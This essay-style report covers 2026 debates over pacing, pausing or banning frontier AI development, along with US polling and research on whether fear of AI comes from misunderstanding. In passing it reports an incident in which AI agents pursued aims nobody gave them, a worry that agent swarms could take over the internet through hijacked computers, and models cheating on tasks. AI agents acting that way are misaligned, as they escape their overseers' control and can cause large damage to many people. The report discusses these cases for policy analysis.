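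The argument depends heavily on the claims that training fails to instil the intended goals and that there will be only one try. Unlike evolution, developers can look for a bad tendency, change the training and test the model again. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this removes more than the symptoms people happen to notice. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. The agents pursued aims that nobody had given them, much as the book would lead one to expect. But people survived the failure and could study it, which is some evidence that developers will get warnings before the worst happens.

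Someone can support a ban on developing superintelligence without believing that disaster is nearly certain. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

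Neither condition comes with a way to measure whether it has been met. Scientists will find it hard to agree about the safety of a machine that nobody has built. Engineers can sometimes agree about a new bridge or reactor before it is built because they have a good theory of how it could fail. Nobody has such a theory for large neural networks, though the signers could fairly answer that the lack of one is a reason for the ban.

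The demand for public support has no real equivalent in the companies' proposals. It also makes it more important than usual whether fear of AI comes from misunderstanding. If people resist AI mainly because they misunderstand it, requiring their support would let a mistake hold up a valuable technology, but if they understand it well enough, the requirement would give a veto to the people who have to live with the risk.

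### How Amodei came to favour pacing

Until 2025 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026 Amodei called for stricter rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest ones for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, after which the government could block or reverse a release. He thought AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but did not want to write rules for that situation yet. He also rejected the idea that the industry merely had a PR problem and called public concern justified, according to The Decoder.

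That month Anthropic also said that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this with some suspicion. In July the staff letter asked the US government to help create that option. Its signers wanted an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Stan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter. The tools would presumably include ways to measure how much of the research AI is doing and to confirm that a rival has kept a promise to slow down.

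By September Amodei wanted to start slowing down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the building of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

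Each reason makes the other more serious. Fast progress leaves developers less time to repair badly aligned agents, and it would be less worrying if the agents behaved well. The forecast of 6 to 12 months is the weakest part of the argument, because Amodei offers it as a worry and does not show how he arrived at it.

Amodei's three-step plan starts with embedded evaluators because they would make later promises verifiable. Anthropic adopted that step without waiting for anyone else. The second step, an agreement among companies in democratic countries, would in some forms be legally difficult without government support. The third is an approach to authoritarian governments. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

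### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks it down into five parts:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed outsiders test the models and can block internal training as well as releases.
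- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside the labs, much as supervisors work inside banks.
- **A speed limit:** developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** developers may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

In June, Amodei mainly wanted the power to block a product. The November outline would let outsiders intervene before a product exists, when a model might already be helping to build its successor.

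The speed limit works by slowing the process in which each AI model helps build the next. If developers must wait *w* days before using a new model this way, there can be at most 365/*w* generations a year. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow about six generations a year at 60 days and four at 90. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, which would allow 26. A limit like this has little effect while each generation takes many months to build, but it would have a large effect if AI cut that time to a few weeks.

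It wouldn't limit the size of each improvement, though. A developer could also make a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant enough to trigger the wait. The thresholds in the last part of the outline are supposed to prevent this, but somebody still has to decide where to set them.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points but thinks Anthropic's overall approach is far too weak.

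### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they want the labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

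Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman would also limit how far it gets ahead of people. Their reason is that even if developers aligned AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, extra time for alignment research won't be enough. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which brings them close to the people who want a ban.

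They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each time the model predicts the next piece of a text, it assigns some probability to the piece that actually follows. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of these probabilities. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better prediction.

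This number is convenient, but it's an odd measure of how much smarter AI is than people, because language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly as agents if one has had much more training on completing tasks.

Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that they don't say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a bit harsh for a first proposal, but limits that loosen over time won't restrain anyone until somebody sets a specific number and a penalty for exceeding it.

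| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would let development continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months and shared safety protocols |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All progress towards superintelligence | No date or measurable test |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Building superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
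| Amodei | The growth of frontier capabilities | Waiting periods and matching gains in safety |
| OpenAI | How far AI exceeds human ability | Adequate safeguards at each threshold |

### Whether pacing leaves the danger in place

Amodei opposes a pause because of AI's benefits, the danger from authoritarian states, and his belief that developers can build AI safely. This last belief is central to his disagreement with campaigners for a ban. He thinks the risks depend heavily on how carefully people build AI, and that good choices can make them very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

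Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts it will be enough for superintelligence. He also criticises what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. A company can set that example only by staying near the front, which encourages everyone else to go faster. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

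If alignment gets easier with practice, and lessons from each model mostly carry over to the next, pacing could work very well, and a ban would give up the benefits of AI for little extra safety. But if methods that work on today's models fail once a model understands its own training better than its developers do, pacing would only delay the disaster by a year or two. Good behaviour from current models can't show which scenario is right, because someone who expects the methods to fail later can still expect them to work now.

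Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but a ban might be easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. To enforce a speed limit, they would have to judge whether a model was significantly more capable than the last one and whether researchers had secretly used it. But countries would have to give up much more under a ban, so they would be less likely to agree to it and would gain more by cheating.

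Anthropic's June remark about a temporary pause seems to conflict with Amodei's November view that a pause is undesirable. The two are compatible if he wants to be able to pause in an emergency and thinks the emergency hasn't arrived. But the only thing he says would count as an emergency is a change in his own company's beliefs.

### What to do with the extra time

Amodei says the problem with calls for a slowdown in 2023 was always the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

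He thinks the models of 2026 are different because they misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. When a model cheats on a task, for example, researchers can look for the part of its training that encouraged cheating, change it, and see whether the cheating stops, which they couldn't do with a model too weak to cheat.

This is a good answer about alignment experiments, but it's a little unfair to the 2023 letter. Its signers wanted time to set up auditors, regulators and shared protocols, and that work could have started without a dangerous model to study. In June Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances quickly. Legislators who began in 2023 might have had a working law by 2026. He replies that nobody then knew what form the risks would take, so an early law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He may be right about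 detailed rules, but governments could still have trained inspectors.

His argument could also justify waiting again each year, because next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei's argument depends on there being a period when models are advanced enough to be informative but can't yet do irreversible harm, and he thinks that period has begun. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from such models will carry over to a superintelligence. They would rather use the time for other work, such as finding ways to make human researchers more intelligent. That could take decades, which helps explain why they want a ban with no end date.

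Extra time also achieves nothing unless people use it for safety work. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and spends a year on each model. If it takes 18 months instead, they do 150 researcher-years of work, but if it doubles the team and keeps to the original schedule, they do 200. Hiring could therefore achieve more than delay, and supporters of speed can reasonably ask why labs don't hire more safety researchers instead. One reason is that some work can't go faster with more people, such as watching how a model behaves over several months or getting a law through Congress. Another is that experienced researchers are scarce, so a lab may have to take them from the teams that make models more capable. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and is moving more than 100 others, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips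 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Some safety work can take place outside AI companies. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's essay on pacing, mentioned better security around biology labs as another use for the time a slowdown would provide. Better security would help even if researchers made no progress on alignment.

### Charges of self-interest

Andreessen accused AI executives of encouraging alarm so that regulation would shut out their competitors. In 2026 people who share much of the alarm made similar accusations against Anthropic. The company's June remarks about a pause came days after it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO). Scientific American reported that sceptics read such announcements as business strategy. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* added that Anthropic would keep earning billions from its existing models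 if its competitors paused.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he wasn't worried enough to delay the IPO. Karpf says all the proposals benefit Anthropic, since the government would make its rivals adopt practices Anthropic already follows.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can do their job. The government puts supervisors inside banks and can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator at Anthropic has no such power. If the evaluators earn far less than the employees they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed as a check on its client Enron.

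Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary evaluators. The November outline would make evaluators a legal requirement and give them the power to block a model, which answers part of the objection but leaves the problem of pay. Musk has suggested instead that competitors get a week or two to examine each new model. Huamani reports that he thinks competitors would have an incentive to keep one another honest. They would also have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults, so somebody neutral would still have to judge the results.

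On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's IPO, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that it warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". The center accuses the company of advertising self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The IPO raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

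Soares and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and several people who run their own AI companies. The statement is poor evidence that the signers agree about the danger, because someone who fears self-improving AI can read it as a charge of recklessness, while someone who doesn't can read it as a charge of hypocrisy.

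凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the full text of Amodei's long reply to a critic in December. Much of his defence concerns SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He says every large AI company hated the bill and that it had no chance in its original form, so he spent weeks drafting amendments that might have saved it. To critics this looked like weakening a safety law, but he says he was trying to get the strongest law that could pass. He also read economists' work on regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, and concluded that it happens in some industries but that most of the accusations about AI make little sense.

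He conceded more about a federal draft that leaked in 2026. He wrote that Anthropic shouldn't have made it look like a complete bill and that the part overriding state laws was too broad. He also said he hadn't read it. That may be true, but a company that wants the public to trust its account of its lobbying can't expect much credit for a draft its chief executive hadn't read.

Some terms of the November outline count against the charge of capture. It exempts small companies far from the frontier, which is unusual for a scheme to keep out newcomers. It would also leave states free to pass stricter laws and victims free to sue, and Anthropic would gain little from either. The speed limit is more ambiguous, because it would most restrict the company with the best models for AI research but could also make it harder for the others to catch up. Investors don't seem to have expected the plan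 to cost Anthropic much. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

None of this affects the case for a ban, whose main advocates don't sell AI, or refutes the case for pacing. The Center for AI Safety's own complaint makes most sense if self-improving AI is dangerous. Karpf, Nadella and the center largely agree that companies shouldn't write the rules alone, and the companies' self-interest is a better reason for that than for rejecting pacing.

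### Bills in Congress

凤凰网 reports that Amodei plans to spend the next few months pushing for strong rules in Congress and in the states. He isn't sure Anthropic will draft another bill, but he says it will support other people's bills or try to amend them, depending on how well they fit the ideas in his November outline. Mowshowitz lists three federal bills that Amodei already supports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), but these are meant to restrain China rather than slow American developers.

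In his December reply, Amodei argued that a regulator with unlimited power to block models might be less strict than one that has to justify its decisions in court. He reasoned that an agency that never has to explain itself can become careless. He gave no examples, and the argument suits a company that would rather not face such a regulator.

The law's timing may be a bigger problem than its wording. Amodei thought a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, but he fears Congress will take several years to act.

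## Public opinion surveys: do people fear AI because they misunderstand it?

Americans agree about AI's pace far more than the industry's leaders do. In late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

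Amodei's appeal can't be the main reason. When Pew asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February, 63% already said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). When Pew surveyed people again in October, more Americans were worried that AI was moving too fast (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*), so the autumn's warnings may have added to the worry.

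The exact figures depend partly on the answers a pollster offers. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, while 19% called the pace about right. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone gave an opinion on the pace, and 27% called it about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In a May YouGov poll for The Economist, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

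People answering these questions didn't have to say what they would give up to slow AI down. Someone who is tired of finding a chatbot in every app may answer "too quickly" without a view on how companies train frontier models. The polls are good evidence of unease about speed, but they don't show how many people would support pacing, a pause or a ban.

### What people worry about

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

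Almost all of the rise since 2021 happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed within two points of that since (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the open letter asking for a pause came out in March 2023, so the timing fits both people's first experience of chatbots and public alarm about them. It fits less well with the idea that each new warning from an insider frightens more people, because the warnings continued after 2023 but the overall figure hardly moved.

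Job loss is one of the most common worries about AI. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next 10 years in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University. These people may be wrong, but economists also disagree about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, so expecting losses isn't a sign of ignorance.

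About as many people worry about privacy. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought AI would make it more secure. Park also reports that the numbers who expect AI to harm the environment and school education have risen sharply, mainly because young adults have become more worried about both.

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because it's easy to call something important and hardly anyone would want AI to escape human control. The answers about other goals are more informative. Only about half attached the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Most of the public doesn't seem persuaded by the rivalry with China, which Trump and Zuckerberg treat as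 a main reason for speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

One person can have several kinds of fear at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which robots try to wipe out humanity. Huang could fairly call the fear of killer robots science fiction, but learning how self-driving trucks work might well make Theusch more worried about his job.

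### Whom people trust

Some people who oppose fast development may distrust the people in charge more than the technology, as Amodei suggested. In February, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

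Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Republicans without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% between 2024 and 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. It is unlikely that Republicans came to understand AI much better in those two years while Democrats came to understand it much less, so the change of president is a better explanation. At least on this question, people seem to be judging who will use the power to regulate.

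Distrust of the regulator hasn't made people want less regulation. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue. An earlier survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, found majorities in favour of government regulation, shared rules among companies and independent testing by experts. Independent testing would make sense to someone who trusts neither companies nor politicians, though a government hostile to regulation might still have to appoint the testers.

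*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) statistically mapped which survey answers predict which others. It concluded that awareness of AI depends on how much information people come across, but that support for regulating it depends more on trust, perceived risk and whether people think existing policy is adequate. If this is right, better information could make people more aware of AI without reducing their support for regulation.

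### The deficit model and its record

The deficit model is much older than the dispute over AI. In the 1980s, surveys in Europe and America found that most people knew little textbook science, and many scientists and officials blamed this for public suspicion of nuclear power and genetic engineering. Researchers have been testing that explanation ever since.

The largest early test, *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008), combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. The surveys asked people whether statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made" were true or false, and what they thought of science. After adjusting for other differences between people, the researchers found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science in general. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*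 (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey and found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

So the deficit model has some support, but attitudes to science in general are a poor guide to attitudes to a particular technology. Allum and colleagues found that the link between knowledge and approval varied much more between fields of science than between cultures. They also describe a British study in which people who knew more science were less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study they describe, people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or against it, so knowledge may sometimes make an opinion firmer without making it more favourable.

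*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence for the industry's view. According to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019), the researchers asked more than 2,000 American and European adults how well they understood genetically modified food, then tested their knowledge. The most extreme opponents thought they knew the most but scored the lowest. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy. If the most extreme opponents of AI are similar, they will be hard to teach because they will think they already understand it.

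However, more than 90% of the participants opposed GM food to some degree, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Foes of genetically modified foods know less than they think, study finds* (2019). Even if all the participants without objections, at most 10% of the total, were in the better-informed half, they would make up at most 20% of that half, and the other 80% or more would still have had some objection. Ignorance may help explain why some people's opposition was so extreme, but it can't explain why opposition was so common.

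The researchers also did not find this pattern for climate change. They suspected that the subject had become so political that people's attitudes depended more on which group they belonged to than on what they knew. The same may be happening with AI, given the 22-point gap between the parties on whether it is developing too quickly. Scientists also broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are safe to eat, so someone who learns more can move towards an expert consensus, but AI researchers have no such consensus on the danger of superintelligence.

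### Knowing about AI and wanting to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at better-informed customers, which the studies indicate was probably a mistake.

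AI literacy here means what people know about AI, and six of the studies measured it with multiple-choice tests. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating about 0.05 lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. This could be because conscientious students both learn more and cheat less. But another study, in which 401 adults reported which AI tools they had used in the previous six months, also found that better-informed people used them less. Adjusting for general knowledge, enthusiasm for technology and desire for independence made little difference.

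Tully and colleagues think AI appeals more to people who don't know how it works because it seems magical to them. Someone who believes a chatbot must have a sense of humour to judge a joke will be more impressed than someone who knows it is matching patterns. The researchers tested this by varying the tasks. When a task didn't seem to need human qualities such as emotion, the better-informed people were the ones who preferred AI.

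They also compared 27 countries, using a 2021 Ipsos survey of attitudes to AI products and an index of each country's AI talent. Countries with twice the score on the index were about 6 percentage points less receptive. Once the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, education and income, this difference shrank to under 4 points, so part of the apparent effect of AI literacy came from differences in development. The index also includes measures such as AI job titles and programming activity, which reflect the skills of a country's engineers more than the knowledge of its average citizen. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of 24 other countries than in the United States, but countries differ in too many ways for this to show much about the effect of knowledge.

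The industry's speakers are right that people who know less about AI tend to fear it more. In a study of 1,000 adults, Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy were more afraid of AI's impact on humanity, but also more willing to adopt it. They also thought AI was less capable.

The link is weak, though. The researchers report a *t* statistic of −3.56 with 998 degrees of freedom, from which one can work out the correlation between literacy and fear:

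*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + 998) = −3.56 / √1,010.7 ≈ −0.11

Squaring this gives about 0.013, so differences in literacy account for only about 1% of the variation in fear. Short tests measure knowledge imperfectly, so the true link may be stronger, but a correlation twice as large would still account for only 5%. The link between literacy and willingness to adopt AI was weaker still in that study, at about −0.07. That link was much stronger, at about −0.32, when the researchers asked a representative American sample whether they would prefer AI or a person to do five tasks.

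These results also show why willingness to use AI is a bad measure of support for faster development. Someone might use a chatbot every day and still want a ban on superintelligence, while a person who finds chatbots useless might see no reason to slow anything down. In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) warn that education could reduce adoption by making AI seem less magical.

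### Young adults and the effect of experience

In Pew's surveys, Americans did not become less worried about AI as more of them used it. The share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both years. If familiarity reduced worry, that share should have fallen.

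Gallup found something similar when it asked people to rate their own knowledge. The share who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. But people's ratings of their own knowledge aren't reliable, as the GM food study showed, so a supporter of the industry could reply that Americans have only come to think they understand AI.

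The overall figures hide large changes within age groups. This table gives the percentage of each group who told Pew they were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Younger people also use AI more. In February, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, as did 37% of people aged 50 and over. Greater use has not been enough to win over young people, though those who use AI most may still be less worried than others their age.

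Something else must have changed for young adults, possibly their job prospects or their trust in businesses. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

Fear for jobs can't be the whole explanation, because a May poll by CBS News (2026) found young people somewhat less likely than the middle-aged to expect job losses. CBS suggested that this might be because young people were more familiar with AI. That would support the deficit model, but it is only a guess, and the age groups differ in many other ways.

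### How age can create or hide a link

Imagine a survey of 500 young and 500 old people, in which 400 of the young and 100 of the old are well informed about AI. Suppose that knowledge has no effect on worry, but that 30% of the young and 50% of the old are worried. The well-informed group then contains 120 worried young people and 50 worried old people, or 34% of the group. The poorly informed group contains 30 worried young people and 200 worried old people, or 46%. This gap comes entirely from the difference in age, but it could be mistaken for evidence that ignorance causes fear.

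Now suppose that knowledge does reduce worry, by 12 points at any age, but that young people are more worried than old people for other reasons. The same arithmetic makes the effect of knowledge vanish:

| Percentage who are worried | Young, well informed | Young, poorly informed | Old, well informed | Old, poorly informed | All well informed | All poorly informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age creates a link | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 46 |
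| Age hides a link | 48 | 60 | 28 | 40 | 44 | 44 |

If knowledge reduces worry by *d* points within each age group, and old people are *a* points more worried than equally informed young people, then the poorly informed are *d* + 0.6*a* points more worried than the well informed. The 0.6 is the difference between the share of young people who are well informed (80%) and the share of old people who are (20%). In the first case, *d* is 0 and *a* is 20, which gives a gap of 12 points. In the second, *d* is 12 and *a* is −20, which gives 0.

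The invented figures resemble a real change. In 2021 Pew found people aged 65 and over 12 points more concerned than those under 30, but by 2026 the gap was 4 points. A survey that ignored age could therefore have found a link between ignorance and fear in 2021 and a much weaker one in 2026, even if the effect of knowledge had stayed the same.

Income can mislead in the same way. Richer people usually have more education, and a rise in their electricity bill hurts them less. If they worry less about AI, that could be because they understand it better or because it threatens them less.

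Researchers deal with this by comparing people of the same age, income and education, but they can adjust only for what they have measured. Distrust of technology companies, for example, could make a person both reluctant to try AI and afraid of it. Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show whether ignorance causes fear or fear affects how much people learn, since fear might make someone read more about AI or avoid the subject. Pew could learn a little more by following the same panel members over several years to see whether their worries fall after they start using chatbots, but the people who start may differ from those who don't. Randomised trials avoid that problem because chance decides who gets the information.

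### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres on 40 of the measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall voted against data centres.

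A vote is better evidence of what people want than a survey answer, because it has consequences. But these places aren't a fair sample of the country. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so the votes probably took place where opposition was already strong. A vote against a data centre also isn't necessarily a vote against AI, since someone could want better chatbots but not want to live beside a data centre.

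The voters' main concerns were local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Mahoney also describes worries about water shortages and air pollution, especially in Black neighbourhoods, where campaigners have long fought for a say in what companies build near their homes.

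Part of this dispute is factual. Residents and a developer may disagree about how much a data centre will raise electricity bills, and an independent study could show that one side is wrong. If residents have greatly overestimated the increase, the misunderstanding claim is true of them, and accurate figures should reduce their opposition.

People with conflicting interests can still disagree after they agree on the facts. Imagine a data centre that would pay a town $5 million a year in tax and add $100 a year to the electricity bills of 20,000 households. The town as a whole would be $3 million a year better off. But a tenant who pays the extra $100 and gets nothing from the town's new spending would be worse off, and fully understanding the project would only make her more certain of that. She might change her mind if the town cut her local taxes by more than $100 a year or the company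 paid for the extra electricity.

The same distinction applies to jobs. A truck driver may be wrong about how soon self-driving trucks will arrive, but his interest in keeping his income isn't a mistake that a better explanation could correct.

Meta has promised to keep energy prices from rising near its data centres, which could help show why residents oppose them. If bills stay flat and residents can verify this, opposition based on bills should fall. If people in those towns still vote against data centres, they probably care more about water, pollution or having a say in the decision.

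## Experiments: what changes when people are told more about AI

Few trials directly test whether fear of AI comes from misunderstanding. Researchers who teach people about AI usually measure what they learn and whether they trust its answers, but not whether they fear it or want it slowed down. Those who show people warnings usually measure worry a few minutes later. So far, lessons seem to do little to increase trust in AI, and warnings make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. One long discussion of chatbots left people slightly more positive about AI.

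### Teaching people how AI works

If people fear AI because they don't know what it is, as Andreessen implied, learning how developers train it should reassure them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training, while 133 others had a different lesson. The role-players then reported higher AI literacy, averaging 55.2 points compared with 51.4 for the others. The gap is about 0.58 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), which is fairly large for one lesson. But trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the others. The researchers suspect trust fell because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

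Low trust isn't the same as fear, though. Someone who learns that chatbots invent facts may trust them less and also stop believing that they could take over the world. Something like this may have happened in the small workshop described in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026). Participants' trust in chatbots' information and advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, while their general attitude to AI, measured partly by asking whether AI is dangerous, improved from 3.23 to 3.59. But a before-and-after comparison alone can't show that the workshop caused either change.

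Other trials measure only how much people think they have learned. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people who used interactive lessons on language models rated their own AI literacy at 3.56 beforehand and 3.77 afterwards. A comparison group given static material also rated themselves significantly higher afterwards.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), an overview of earlier research, concludes that AI literacy recalibrates trust rather than simply raising it. In one study it describes, people with more general digital skills trusted medical AI more, but people who knew more about AI itself trusted it less. A good lesson might therefore make people more worried about some uses of AI and less worried about others, leaving their average worry unchanged.

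Small trials would probably miss an effect of knowledge on fear even if there was one. The correlation between literacy and fear that Tully and colleagues found was about −0.11. Suppose that all of it exists because knowledge reduces fear. A lesson that raised literacy by 0.58 standard deviations would then reduce fear by

0.58 × 0.11 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations.

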